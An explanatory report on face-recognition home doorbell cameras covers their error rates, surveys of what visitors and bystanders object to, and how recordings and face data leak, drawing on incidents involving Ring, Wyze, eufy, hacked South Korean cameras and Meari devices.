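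NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to similar facial anatomy, and says they occur even in pristine pictures. Software can make more of them for a group that was under-represented in its training images. The risk also depends on whose profiles are in the library, because people tend to falsely match others of their own age, sex and ancestry. Suppose all 50 profiles belong to one demographic group, whose members falsely match each other at a rate of 1 in 2,000, while outsiders match them at 1 in 100,000. The camera would have a 2.5% chance of misnaming a stranger from that group and a 0.05% chance of misnaming an outsider. The people it is most likely to misname are therefore those who resemble the household's friends and relatives, particularly if they belong to a group for which the software already performs badly.

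Missed matches depend more on the picture. According to NIST, they rise when a camera underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and when nobody adjusts it for very tall or short people. A doorbell camera is fixed at one height. Ring recommends mounting its doorbells 1.2 m above the ground, so they film most adults from below. On a dark porch, the camera might label an owner's dark-skinned relative a stranger more often than a fair-skinned one, even though both have profiles.

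Ring says it tests its models across gender, ethnicity, age and appearance, but does not publish the results. On its help page, Ring acknowledges that misidentification can occur but gives no false match rate, miss rate, match threshold or minimum face size. Google's and Apple's owner pages do not give these figures either, so a buyer cannot tell which row of the table above applies to their camera.

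Published tests of home cameras do not establish how often they misname people. An older CNET comparison of five brands, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution carried, found that one camera was poor at recognising faces and even at noticing them. Tom's Guide's *Google vs. Ring vs. Arlo* compared the AI detection of six cameras rather than their face recognition. Reviewers also tend to test recognition with a few people they know, which reveals misses but very few false matches. If the chance of misnaming a stranger were 0.5%, a reviewer who tested 20 strangers would see no mistake about nine times in ten. To show with 95% confidence that the chance was below 0.5%, the reviewer would need to test about 600 different strangers without a single false match.

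### What happens after a wrong name or an "unfamiliar" alert

A false match at a home usually gives a stranger the name of someone the owner trusts. The owner may then ignore a visitor they would otherwise have checked, and the video history will show a visit the named person never made. If the owner has muted alerts for that person, they may get no alert. Ring advises owners to keep alerts on for everyone so they do not miss important events.

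The consequences are worse if the profile belongs to someone the owner distrusts. An owner could name a face "parcel thief", and the camera would then give that label to the next person it matched to the face. Shops have already mislabelled people this way on a large scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for alleged shoplifters. Because of bad matches, staff confronted customers, banned some of them and searched an 11-year-old girl. The same review counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors as of March 2026. These cases did not start with home cameras, but they show how readily people act on a wrong match when it supports a suspicion.

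Strangers can also suffer when the camera is right. A "New Face" alert about a replacement postal worker is accurate, but it draws attention to the worker because the household has not met them. If 3 of the example doorbell's 8 daily callers were new, it would send about 1,100 such alerts a year. Even if one of those callers were a thief, nearly all the others would be harmless.

Some doorbell owners have treated unfamiliar callers as suspects even without face recognition. In *Your AI Doorbell Knows Who's at the Door Before You Do*, Long describes how police stopped a Black estate agent after doorbell users found it "suspicious" that the agent had rung their bell. Long argues that sorting faces into familiar and unfamiliar would make such reactions more likely.

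Larger studies have looked at Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing clips and safety warnings. Vice's *Amazon's Home Security Company Is Turning Everyone Into Cops* reviewed more than 100 posts visible from an address in Brooklyn over two months and found that most of the people users reported as "suspicious" were people of colour. That sample covers only one area. Calacci, Shen and Pentland (2022), in *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell*, mapped use of the app across the continental United States and then studied Los Angeles in detail. They found that users there presented people on video as criminal or suspicious. They also found some evidence that people in white neighbourhoods bordering non-white areas used the app to keep other racial groups out.

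The Markup, an American news organisation, examined a random sample of Neighbors posts that the Los Angeles police had received. More than 30% did not describe criminal activity, according to a summary by the NCJA, an American criminal justice association. Some reported behaviour such as "checking cars". In its investigation, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Cameras, cops and paranoia* (2023), The Markup warned that such posts put people at greater risk of violence from police or vigilantes, and that people of colour bear more of that risk.

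Axios' *Amazon's neighborhood watch app raises discrimination, privacy fears* (2019) reported that Ring responded to earlier criticism by saying users could flag racial profiling in the app. Ring also denied using face recognition at the time. The evidence from Neighbors therefore shows how some owners treated strangers on video before Ring offered the feature. No one has yet tested whether a "New Face" alert makes an owner more suspicious than a plain "Person" alert, but a company could find out by showing owners the same clips under both labels.

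## Finding out what visitors and neighbours object to

A doorbell camera with face recognition would bother some of the people it records even if it never confused two faces. A courier, for example, might object to being correctly recognised by a stranger's camera every week. To find out what people mind about home cameras, researchers have interviewed nannies and cleaners, surveyed owners and guests, and designed fictional products. Most of them asked about cameras or smart devices in general, and very few asked about face recognition.

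### Whether "creepy" is a usable test

People often call a camera creepy before they can say what is wrong with it. *Creepy Technology* (2021), a paper on how to define and measure the feeling, reviewed earlier privacy research and found that the word commonly refers to a sense, often not put into words, that a technology is going to violate an ethical principle the person holds. Some of this research contrasts such intuitive concern with considered concern, which is more rational. A dog walker who stiffens when they see a doorbell camera has an intuitive concern. It becomes a considered one if the walker later learns that the doorbell may keep an unnamed face for 30 days and decides that this is too long.

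In 2013 the lawyers Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky argued that companies often strike people as creepy without breaking a privacy law or doing obvious harm. This can happen when a company launches a new technology, or finds a new use for an old one, before people have settled how to behave around it. It can also happen when a company follows the norms of engineers and marketers and the public has different ones. Features that end someone's obscurity are a typical cause. For example, neighbours could always see a dog walker from a front window, but a camera that recognises faces also lets them identify the walker and keep a record, which they rarely did before.

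One objection to the theory is that if people feel uneasy because manners have not yet adapted to a technology, their unease should fade as they get used to it, and would therefore reflect novelty rather than harm. *Monitoring Pets, Deterring Intruders, and Casually Spying on Neighbors* (Tan, Wong and colleagues, 2022) cites some evidence of fading, from earlier research in which people became less anxious about surveillance cameras in the home as they got used to them. But that research followed people who used the cameras, and getting used to a camera at home may not make someone less uneasy about one on a stranger's doorstep.

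People may also stop complaining because they have given up. *Exploring the Privacy Concerns of Bystanders in Smart Homes* (Alshehri, Spielman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 200 owners of smart home devices and 100 people who owned none. About 27% of the non-owners felt indifferent about other people's devices collecting their data. Of these, 40% thought they had no privacy rights in someone else's home, 32% felt helpless because everything collects data, and only 28%, or seven or eight people, accepted the data collection in exchange for useful features.

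A bigger problem with creepiness as a test is that people can react only to what they notice. The courier may dislike the doorbell's glowing ring but never hear about the faceprint that lets the owner find every recorded visit. A designer could pass the test by making the lens smaller and the light dimmer. It is more useful to treat the word as a reason to ask questions. When someone calls a camera creepy, the designer can ask what they expect it to do, then check whether it does that.

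### Three ideas from Pierce's study of home cameras

According to *Creepy Technology*, the design researcher James Pierce concluded that minute details in the design of home devices affected how creepy they were. In a 2019 study, Pierce examined home security cameras through a series of design exercises and used invented products to explore where the technology might go. This method can expose a problem before anyone builds the product that causes it, but Pierce did not survey the public, so the study cannot show how many people would mind.

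Pierce named three patterns to look for. Digital leakage is the tendency of digital information to be shared, stolen or misused without the knowledge of the people it concerns, sometimes to their harm. It covers ordinary behaviour as well as crime. For example, if an owner forwards a clip of the courier slipping on the step, the recording has leaked, even though the owner had the right to open it.

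Hole-and-corner applications are functions that a company hides from the people they affect, or plays down, often because those people gain nothing from them. Tan and colleagues, whose team included Pierce, mention a speculative scenario from the 2019 study in which a camera tracks a nanny's emotions. Ring's library of unnamed faces only partly fits the definition. Ring describes the library openly on a help page written for owners, but a courier whose face is in the library has no reason to read it.

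Foot-in-the-door devices are products that make a technology normal and so prepare people to accept later features they might have rejected at first. The name comes from a persuasion technique in which agreeing to a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a larger one. With a doorbell camera, only the owner agrees to the requests, so even if the owner's attitude shifts, there is no reason to assume that the courier's does.

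Most privacy research has missed this difference. The courier's main relationship is with the owner, but *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), which also used invented camera scenarios to find out what people value, observes that researchers have traditionally studied the "vertical" relationship between device owners and the companies that collect their data.

### Is Ring's doorbell a foot in the door?

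Ring's recent history looks like a good example of Pierce's third idea. In 2019 the company denied using face recognition. In November 2025 it said it would add the feature to 2K and 4K devices, and it has since extended it to many older 1080p models and to Canada. Neighbours may have stopped noticing the older doorbells by then.

There is also an innocent explanation. Companies commonly launch a demanding feature on their best hardware. An older doorbell only has to send a good enough picture to Amazon's cloud, so Ring could extend the feature to older models once it was satisfied with the results at close range. Launching in a new country may require legal checks first. In its statement about 2K and 4K devices, Ring did not promise to limit the feature to them, and owners still have to turn it on.

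Both accounts can be true, because Pierce's definition concerns a product's effect, not the company's motive. A company that never planned to add face recognition could still have made it easier to accept. The dates show that Ring expanded the feature quickly, but not that doorbells changed anyone's mind, and the campaigners and the senator who objected at the launch had clearly not been persuaded. Netatmo's history also counts against a general rule, since the company marketed its indoor camera for its face recognition from the start.

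To test this idea properly, researchers could ask people on streets with many ordinary doorbell cameras, and people on streets with few, whether a neighbour's camera should recognise them. If the idea is right, those who have lived among the cameras longest should object least, even after the researchers allow for other differences between the streets. Asking the same people again a few years later would make the test better, because people who dislike cameras may avoid streets that have them.

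### Who receives the recording, and what for

Specific questions get more useful answers than "Is this creepy?" The most detailed figures come from *Who Cares?*, a survey of 761 people in the United States published by Frik, Zhan and colleagues in 2025. It draws on the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting. The same clip can flow in different ways, so people may accept an owner checking it to see if a parcel has arrived but resent the owner sending it to a group chat.

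Each participant imagined one scenario, as either a device's owner or a bystander. The owner and bystander were housemates, an Airbnb host and guest, friends during an overnight visit, or an employer and a domestic worker. The device was a camera, a smart speaker or a smart door lock in a shared indoor space. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how acceptable it would be to share the bystander's data with various recipients for various purposes. They gave 33,674 ratings in all.

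The recipient and the purpose affected the ratings most. Frik and colleagues report the effects as changes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An 82% fall in the odds is not the same as 82% fewer people, so the last column below converts each result into a share of people, assuming for illustration that half would accept the comparison case.

| Recipient or purpose | Change in the odds of a more favourable rating | Share accepting, if half accept the comparison case |
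|---|---|---|
| **Recipient:** device owner | Comparison case | 50% |
| Manufacturer's employees | 59% lower | 29% |
| Government body | 59% lower | 29% |
| Another company's employees | 77% lower | 19% |
| Owner's friends, family or neighbours | 82% lower | 15% |
| **Purpose:** safety of people in the home | Comparison case | 50% |
| Investigating a crime | 77% higher | 64% |
| Fixing or improving the device | 50% lower | 33% |
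| Enforcing house rules | 68% lower | 24% |
| Sharing a memory | 75% lower | 20% |
| Product or service recommendations | 79% lower | 17% |
| Monitoring work | 82% lower | 15% |

Participants found sharing recordings with the owner's own circle less acceptable than sharing with any other recipient, including the manufacturer and the government. They were at least as wary of an owner who passes recordings around as they were of companies and police, which critics of home cameras tend to focus on. Their answers also depended on the purpose. On average, they rejected sharing with the government in general but accepted it for investigating a crime.

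The type of data made less difference. Participants found sharing logs of how someone had used a device slightly more acceptable than sharing audio, and video did not differ significantly from audio. Of the three devices, cameras were more acceptable than speakers but less acceptable than door locks.

### Where owners and visitors agree

Participants in this survey took the role of either owner or bystander, and the two groups agreed more than one might expect. Both generally accepted sharing data for safety and for investigating crime, and both rejected it for product recommendations. Bystanders gave slightly lower ratings on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three-quarters of each group would have accepted a device that did not store the bystander's data.

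They disagreed more about what owners could do with data once they had it. In the owner role, 44% thought it acceptable for owners to share bystanders' data, against 25% in the bystander role. Owners were also more relaxed about storage:

| How long the device keeps a bystander's data | Acceptable in the owner role | Acceptable in the bystander role |
|---|---|---|
| Until it has served its purpose | 77% | 67% |
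| One month | 64% | 53% |
| Until the bystander asks for deletion | 49% | 39% |
| Indefinitely | 10% | 5% |

Ring's 30-day limit for unnamed faces resembles the one-month rule, which a small majority of the bystanders accepted, but repeat visits extend Ring's limit. Its open-ended storage of named faces is closer to the last row, which almost nobody accepted. The survey did not cover faceprints, so the comparison is rough.

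Alshehri and colleagues found a clearer split over what to negotiate. Owners were mostly more willing to bargain over sharing than over collection or storage, whereas nearly all the bystanders wanted a say in both collection and sharing. Owners can agree not to post a clip and still have a working security camera, but it is harder for them to agree not to film.

The two surveys' results may differ partly because of their designs. Frik and colleagues assigned the roles of owner and bystander at random, so both groups contained the same sorts of people. Alshehri and colleagues compared people who had bought smart devices with people who had not, and someone who distrusts cameras is less likely to buy one. Their results may therefore reflect differences in personality and experience as well as in role. This makes their survey closer to real life in one respect, because camera owners and uneasy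 visitors often are different sorts of people.

### Why nobody mentions the camera

In Alshehri and colleagues' survey, 72% of the non-owners felt uncomfortable or vulnerable about data collection in other people's homes. However, 62% did not expect owners to explain what their devices collected, usually because they thought owners probably did not know.

About 70% of the owners understood their own devices' data practices only partly or not at all. Only 42% would tell visitors that the devices were there, and 21% would say what types of data the devices collected. A quarter thought an explanation was unnecessary, and nearly as many did not want to make their guests uncomfortable. One owner assumed that visitors who did not ask "do not really care what the device is doing."

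It is unsafe to assume that visitors who say nothing about a camera don't object to it. Cobb and colleagues surveyed nearly 400 people about other people's smart devices. Saqib and colleagues report that visitors in the survey wanted to know about data collection but hesitated to ask friends and relatives in case it strained the relationship. The host then takes their silence as permission. Cobb and colleagues also found that owners would turn devices off for a good reason, so some of these guests would probably have got what they wanted by asking.

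However, telling visitors about a device may not resolve their objections. In Frik and colleagues' survey, respondents did not find data sharing significantly more or less acceptable when the owner had kept quiet about the device, mentioned it, or explained its data practices in full. Yet when asked what controls bystanders should have, respondents most often suggested disclosure, and 29% of those given the camera scenario did so. People seem to think that owners should tell them about a device, but that telling them does not entitle the owner to share the footage. Frik and colleagues suggest that disclosure may matter more for collecting data than for sharing it, but their survey did not test this.

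### How trust and power change the answers

Owners are more willing to accommodate family members than workers. Alshehri and colleagues asked owners what they would do if a visitor were uneasy about a device. They found that 70% were willing to address a family member's concern, but only 51% were willing to do so for a domestic worker, such as a plumber. About 40% of the owners mentioned safety when workers were in the house. One, who described being small and easy to overpower, kept the devices on for protection and to guard against theft or damage. Such an owner has a real reason to refuse, even though the refusal mostly affects people who are there to earn a living.

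Saqib and colleagues report that domestic workers may also avoid asking about cameras for fear of losing their jobs, and that some employers infer consent when a nanny signs a contract or keeps working after learning about the camera. According to Frik and colleagues' summary of earlier research, nannies understand why parents want a camera and do not always object to one, but they would at least like to know it is there. Other care workers thought security cameras undermined the trust their work depends on.

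The people interviewed most recently were more critical. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) reports on domestic workers in Britain, all of whom were concerned about cameras that identified them, monitored their work or intruded on their daily lives. One felt treated "like an animal" and asked why the household needed cameras everywhere. Another wanted a break area that no device could cover without the workers' consent, and a third objected to employers sharing footage. Many also saw advantages, including one who felt "100% secure" working in a government official's home with bodyguards and more than 20 cameras.

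Survey participants who only imagined such a job answered differently. In one of Frik and colleagues' statistical models, the odds of a favourable rating were about 2.7 times as high for domestic work as for shared housing. Participants also found it fairly acceptable to use the data to enforce house rules in an employer's home. The researchers think the employer's power may partly explain this. People may believe that a boss is entitled to more or that a worker has no choice, and a rating of "acceptable" could reflect either belief.

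Guests can be similarly deferential. In the scenario of an overnight stay with a friend, participants playing the guest accepted the use of door-lock data to enforce house rules, but those playing the host did not. Guests may agree to more than a host would ask for because they depend on the host's hospitality. A designer who looked only at what guests accept could therefore build a more intrusive product than hosts want.

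Couriers lack the trust a friend has and the continuing relationship a nanny has with the family. Saqib and colleagues found that delivery workers and other strangers may be less comfortable than they would be in a familiar place, but tend to feel they can do little about the recording. A company that counted couriers' complaints would therefore probably find few.

### What neighbours have reason to fear

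Neighbours sometimes suspect that the owner watches them for no particular reason, and some owners do. Tan and colleagues interviewed 14 people in the United States for 60 to 90 minutes each. Twelve owned cameras, and all 14 described more than one use. Besides watching for parcels and intruders, owners looked at footage out of curiosity and casually spied on neighbours. One showed how to turn a camera remotely to listen to conversations outside.

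Other uses are easier to defend. One owner's recording showed that a neighbour's son had trespassed and tried to break in. A parent discovered abuse by a caregiver. Another owner got into the habit of saying they would "check the cameras" when they doubted a nephew's story. They later did the same with their own children, but stopped because it felt like using the camera as a weapon. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common these uses are, but some people who install a camera for security find other uses for it, so a neighbour cannot rely on the owner's original reason.

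The two remaining participants had not installed the cameras they dealt with. One lived in a building with a camera. The other, a delivery driver, owned no camera but was filmed by customers' cameras at work and neighbours' cameras at home.

People seem to object less to cameras that are further from their private lives. Saqib and colleagues found that people were generally less concerned about being recorded accidentally by outdoor cameras than about devices indoors, especially in bedrooms and bathrooms. This supports owners who consider a doorbell camera facing the street fairly harmless, although one aimed at the opposite house may record through a bedroom window. There is also little research on neighbours. Of the 63 papers in the review, six covered neighbours on their own property and seven covered strangers such as couriers.

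### What researchers have not asked about face recognition

Almost none of these results are specific to face recognition. Frik and colleagues asked about video, audio and device logs, and Alshehri and colleagues did not name a type of device. Tan and colleagues mention that some cameras recognise familiar faces, but their findings are about home cameras in general. People may well object more strongly to being filmed when the camera can also identify them, but these surveys did not measure that.

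Participants in Frik and colleagues' survey minded logs a little less than recordings, perhaps because a list of times reveals less than a video does. A recognition history is also a list of times, so people might also mind it less than video. But the logs in the survey recorded how someone had used a device, for example by opening a smart lock, whereas a doorbell can log by name someone who has only walked up to the door. People might object more to a list of their visits than to clips that nobody will ever watch.

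The nearest evidence concerns automatic rules. In their review, Saqib and colleagues describe research on rules that owners had set up to link their smart devices, including one that added a journal entry whenever the system detected a particular person. They found no study that had asked bystanders what they thought of such rules, but they cite research in which people saw automatic recognition as more invasive even when it was meant to protect privacy, for instance by stopping the recording when a guest appeared.

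Researchers could fill much of the gap with a small change to Frik and colleagues' method. They could describe the same doorbell clip to several groups and vary only what the camera adds to it: nothing, the word "Person", a stored but unnamed face, or a name. They could then ask separately about the owner, the manufacturer and the police. The survey would show whether people object to the stored face itself or only to the name, and therefore whether a company could satisfy them by deleting unnamed faces immediately.

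### How far the answers apply to a real doorstep

In surveys of imagined situations, people may not predict accurately how they would feel or act in real life, as Frik and colleagues acknowledge. The scenarios also give participants information that a bystander rarely has, for example that an employee of the manufacturer will see the video, and why. Real couriers, who see only a doorbell, may object less because they do not know what happens to the recording, or more because they suspect the worst.

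Invented scenarios let researchers change one detail while keeping everything else the same, which is almost impossible on a real street. Interviews cover people's real experiences, but usually involve few people, often volunteers with a story to tell. Of the 61 papers of original research in Saqib and colleagues' review, 54 used qualitative methods such as interviews and 19 used quantitative ones, with some using both. Researchers therefore know much more about why people object than about how many do.

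The research also covers mostly Western countries. Only 39 of the papers that studied people reported where they had recruited them, and 29 of those drew entirely on the Global North, including 17 on the United States alone. Frik and colleagues' sample was American and 74% white. They also cite a four-country survey whose participants were largely more worried about devices in their own homes than in other people's, which suggests that bystanders don't always mind most.

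Reasons for objecting also vary between places. In Jordan, researchers found that female domestic workers who wear the hijab were especially uncomfortable with cameras that might record them without it. In Malawi, a study raised the concern that smart devices could strengthen men's control over their households. Within Western countries, a worker's legal position also matters. Nannies in an American study worried mainly about their employers, whereas migrant domestic workers in Britain worried most about government surveillance, then scams and harassment, and then monitoring by their employers.

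## Tracing how recordings and face data escape

In the surveys, people judged a recording largely by who received it and why. The courier cannot find out who receives the recording of them, and the owner may not know either. Digital leakage, in Pierce's sense, includes clips an owner chooses to forward, but recordings also escape through company staff, intruders, software faults and uploads the owner did not know about.

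### How to trace one visit

Following one person's visit, such as the courier's Tuesday delivery, is a useful way to start because it includes the owner's phone and any clip the owner forwards, which a diagram of the company's servers would leave out.

1. List everything the visit creates: the clip and its sound, the preview picture, the face images, the faceprint, any name, the alert text, the written description and the time.
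2. For each item, write down every place that holds a copy, including phones, backups and downloads.
3. Name everyone who is able to open each copy, whether or not they are supposed to.
4. Write down what a stranger would learn about the courier if that copy leaked on its own.
5. Note when each copy disappears, and who would tell the courier about a leak.

Suppose the example doorbell uses a cloud service much like Ring's, with face recognition and written descriptions turned on. The main part of the list might look like this:

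| Where the copy is | What it holds about the courier | Who can open it | What a failure would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's video storage | Clips with sound | The owner, people the owner shares the camera with, and the company while it holds a key | Face, voice and the address visited |
| Face library | Face images, faceprint, any name | The owner and the company's recognition system | A means of recognising the courier in other pictures |
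| Event history | Times, alert text, descriptions | The owner, shared users and possibly company staff | A timetable of visits, without any video |
| Household phones | Alerts, preview pictures, saved clips | Anyone who can unlock the phone | The most recent visits, perhaps with a name |
| Messages and posts | Clips the owner has forwarded | Everyone who receives them | Whatever the clip shows, with no end date |
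| Training collection | Clips with labels that reviewers have added | Engineers and contractors | Face and behaviour, possibly long after the owner deletes the original |

The event history needs its own row because its text can leak even if the video doesn't. An entry such as "Chris at Front Door" with a timestamp is enough to place Chris at that address. Under its privacy policy, Ring can still give authorities non-video information when the footage is encrypted, according to TechRepublic's *Ring’s New TAKE Encryption Deletes Video Keys Without Giving Up AI Features*.

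Opening a video usually requires a key. Amazon announced that Ring would start phasing in a new default form of encryption in September 2026. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) explains that the company can use its copy of a video's keys for features the owner has turned on, and deletes that copy after 24 hours. Devices belonging to the owner, or to anyone the owner shares the camera with, keep their own keys. Backups may be in Apple's or Google's cloud storage, or on the camera. A week-old clip may therefore be harder for Ring's staff to open than for someone holding the owner's unlocked phone. The white paper is about stored video, so anyone tracing a Ring doorbell's data has to ask about the face library separately.

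One account can also hold recordings of many people. If the example doorbell keeps clips for 180 days, its 8 daily callers produce 1,440 recorded visits, and passers-by could add up to 36,000 appearances. Some of these will be the same people returning, but when a company reports one affected account, hundreds of people could still be affected.

### What Ring's staff could watch

In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Ring of failing to control access to its customers' videos. Pixel Envy's *U.S. FTC Settles With Amazon Over Insecure Ring Cameras* quotes the agency's Lesley Fair, who wrote that employees and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could see into the bedrooms of customers and their children, and could download and share the videos. Ring settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

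The letter Ring had to send its customers describes the FTC's allegations more mildly. According to the letter, the FTC alleged that more people than necessary had access, and that "a limited number of employees" watched videos without permission or a business reason. Both accounts can be correct if many people were able to watch but only a few did. The tracing list should record everyone with access, since a company may not discover who used that access until much later.

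The FTC also accused Ring of failing to adequately protect accounts from outsiders. According to the agency's press release, hackers taunted several children in their homes with racist slurs and threatened a family with physical harm unless it paid a ransom.

The settlement's terms are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), which a judge signed on 16 June. Ring had 30 days to delete recordings from before 1 March 2018 that staff or contractors had reviewed and labelled for research and development. It had 90 days to delete every "face embedding", the order's term for a faceprint, collected before that date, whether or not anyone had reviewed the video it came from.

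Ring also had 90 days to delete any model or algorithm it could reasonably identify as derived, even partly, from the reviewed recordings. Deleting the recordings alone would not have been enough, because training on a clip changes numbers throughout a model, and those changes remain after the company deletes the clip.

Ring could keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible, but its chief executive had to identify the model and explain the problem in a sworn statement to the FTC. The order does not require anyone to publish that statement. In its press release, the FTC described the deletion terms more broadly, as covering customer videos and face data from before 2018 and any work products derived from the videos. But the order's requirement to delete videos covers only those that people had reviewed and labelled.

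The deletion terms covered old data but did not stop Ring from collecting new faceprints, which it began doing two and a half years later with Familiar Faces. Ring must also run a security programme for 20 years, covering recordings, login details and payment details. Faceprints are not on that list, although the face images stored with them probably count as recordings. Ring must report an incident to the FTC if it discovers unauthorised access to recordings from 10 or more accounts, or if another law requires it to notify a government body about exposed recordings. A leak of faceprints alone might not meet either condition.

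Ring paid $5.8 million, which the FTC said it would use to refund customers. The company also had to email everyone who had held a Ring account before 1 February 2018. The order did not require Ring to count, notify or pay anyone else in the videos, so a nanny filmed in a child's bedroom would have received nothing as a bystander.

A newer dispute involves visitors more directly. Hale (2026), in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*, reports on a proposed class action over what the Familiar Faces feature collects when it works as intended. The claim would therefore not require a leak.

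### Clips that owners donate or sell for training

Ring's settlement still allows people to review recordings in several cases, including when an authorized user has given express consent. The user must agree specifically, and accepting general terms of use is not enough. An authorized user is the main account holder or someone the holder has given access to the account, so consent isn't required from a courier who appears in the recording.

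The order's definition of a protected recording also excludes videos that an account user submits, with express consent, for customer service, marketing or research and development. Ring's new encryption does not cover clips that owners share through its video donation tool. If the owner donates the clip of the courier slipping on the step, there may be another copy in a training collection, where the doorbell's storage period does not apply.

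The difference between donated footage and the footage in the Ring case is smaller for the courier than for the owner. In both cases, a reviewer the courier has never met can watch the courier on video. The owner's consent legitimizes the review of footage from their account, but the courier has still not agreed to it.

A company could also buy clips. Payment might attract more footage than an appeal for donations and encourage owners to send in the most dramatic visits, such as arguments, falls and suspected thefts. Unless the company arranged otherwise, the owner would get the money and the person in the clip would not know about the sale.

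Anyone assessing such a scheme should ask whether the owner needs consent from the people in the clip, whether they can withdraw it later, and what happens to models already trained on the clip. The model's purpose also matters, because software that detects parcels can learn from clips with blurred faces, while face recognition software cannot.

### When Wyze showed pictures to the wrong customers

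On 16 February 2024, cameras made by the American company Wyze went offline. As they reconnected, some customers saw thumbnail images from other people's cameras. Wyze told customers in an email, *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024), that about 13,000 users had received these thumbnails and 1,504 had tapped on them.

The cause was a caching library from another company, not a break-in. A cache keeps temporary copies of data so that a system does not have to look it up each time. When thousands of cameras reconnected at once, the library mixed up which cameras belonged to which users, and the system sent pictures to the wrong accounts.

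Android Authority reported that the 1,504 people who tapped a thumbnail could watch video from those homes. Wyze said in its email that most taps only enlarged the thumbnail, though some could have opened a video. Even a thumbnail can show a person's face and the inside of a home, so an exposure can matter even if no one opened a video.

Both numbers count people who received pictures, so they don't show how many cameras the pictures came from or how many people were in them. One thumbnail could show three guests at a birthday party, and several recipients could have seen the same thumbnail.

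Wyze temporarily removed the tab where the pictures appeared. It then added another check before users could open event videos, and stopped relying on the cache to confirm which user owned which camera. Wyze (2024) said it had notified all users, whether or not the fault had affected them. One version of the email told customers that they had been able to see other people's thumbnails but that nobody had seen theirs. A guest in one of the pictures would have received an email only if they also used Wyze, and the remedies Wyze described did not include payment for guests who didn't.

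The tracing list is therefore incomplete if it names only "the owner" as someone who can open a clip. The company's software identifies the owner each time someone opens the app, and a failure in that check can expose footage even if no password has leaked.

### Faces from a camera sold as local

Eufy, a brand of the electronics company Anker, promised camera buyers that their video and other data would stay at home. Its website told customers that "no one has access to your data but you". On 21 November 2022, the security consultant Paul Moore publicly asked why a eufy doorbell with "local storage" was sending every face to the company's servers without encryption. He also asked why people could watch the camera's stream without logging in, according to Showers (2022), in *Eufy responds to allegations of insecure cameras, violation of privacy laws*.

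9to5Google's *Eufy caught lying about local-only security cameras with footage sent to cloud* also reported that footage remained visible after it should have disappeared. An owner might therefore delete a clip at a visitor's request and mistakenly believe that no copy was left.

Anker initially gave unclear and often misleading answers, according to MacRumors (2023). The company acknowledged that its cameras were not end-to-end encrypted by default only after The Verge threatened to publish a story. It also confirmed that its web portal had provided unencrypted streams and said it had fixed the problem.

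New York's attorney general later reached a $450,000 settlement with three companies that distributed eufy cameras. According to the law firm Hunton's summary of the findings, some streams lacked end-to-end encryption, and people with the web address of an active stream could watch it without proving who they were. The settlement also required the companies to strengthen their protection of customers' data. The penalty went to the state, so it did not compensate the people whose faces the doorbells had uploaded, and it is unclear how many people that was.

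A camera can be accurately described as keeping its clips in "local storage" even if other copies exist elsewhere. For example, an alert with a preview picture usually has to pass through a server before it reaches the owner's phone. Anyone assessing a camera should therefore ask separately about clips, preview pictures, face images and faceprints. Moore's discovery showed that the company's own description was wrong, so it is also useful to check what the device sends.

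### The South Korean intrusions

On 30 November 2025, South Korean police announced that they had caught four people suspected of breaking into about 120,000 internet-connected cameras. The Asia Business Daily's *120,000 IP Cameras Hacked and Footage Sold* (2025) gives separate figures for each suspect:

| Suspect | Cameras | What the suspect did with the footage | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 63,000 | Made 545 illegal videos and sold them | About 35 million won |
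| B | About 70,000 | Made 648 illegal videos and sold them | About 18 million won |
| C | 15,000 | Stored it | None found |
| D | 136 | Stored it | None found |

The camera figures add up to about 148,000, probably because more than one suspect broke into some of the same cameras. The videos included sexual exploitation material. Together, A and B made 1,193 videos, about 62% of everything posted in a year on one illegal website, according to Eye Radio's *South Korea*. Police also arrested three people suspected of buying and viewing material on the site.

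The 120,000 cameras that South Korean police say were hacked may not all have been home cameras, though news reports often described them that way, including The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025). *How IP cameras become South Korea’s quiet privacy risk* (Jo, 2025) discusses the case alongside cameras in hospitals and public facilities as well as homes. The total also doesn't show how many people the cameras recorded, or how many of those people appear in the videos the suspects sold.

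The affected cameras had simple passwords. Digital Today reported that on 7 December the government said it would work with telecoms companies to trace the users and advise them to change their login details. It also planned to require manufacturers to build in stronger password functions, and facilities such as hospitals and swimming pools to use certified products. Some of this was overdue, since the government acknowledged slow progress on measures it had announced a year earlier. In April 2026 it announced a joint security campaign with professional organisations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Beware of IP Camera Hacking*.

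South Korea's response offered bystanders more than the remedies in the American cases did. Authorities promised to remove and block the videos and to give victims legal, medical and counselling support. Because they described this help as for victims rather than customers, a guest filmed in a friend's home might qualify.

Finding such a guest is harder. Eye Radio reported that, early in the investigation, police had visited or notified victims at 58 locations. Telecoms records can identify the household that pays for the connection, but not everyone who has stayed there. Unless investigators recognise the guest in a video, the guest depends on a warning from the host, who may be too embarrassed to pass it on or may not remember who visited.

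### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026 The Verge reported that about 1.1 million baby monitors and security cameras made by the Chinese company Meari Technology had been open to remote access. Sammy Azdoufal, who found the weakness, could reach devices in 118 countries, according to PetaPixel's *Anyone Could Have Been Watching Your Kids on Certain Baby Monitors* (2026). The 1.1 million figure counts devices that an outsider could have reached, unlike the South Korean total, which counts cameras that police say suspects broke into. Intruders may have watched far fewer of the Meari devices.

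The weakness exposed live video, stored photos, email addresses and location data, which together could show a babysitter's face and where they were working. runZero's *Meari unauthenticated alert image access in cloud object storage* describes a related fault affecting the pictures that cameras save when they detect motion. Anyone with a picture's link could open it without logging in, even after the account password was changed, and the link kept working longer than it should have.

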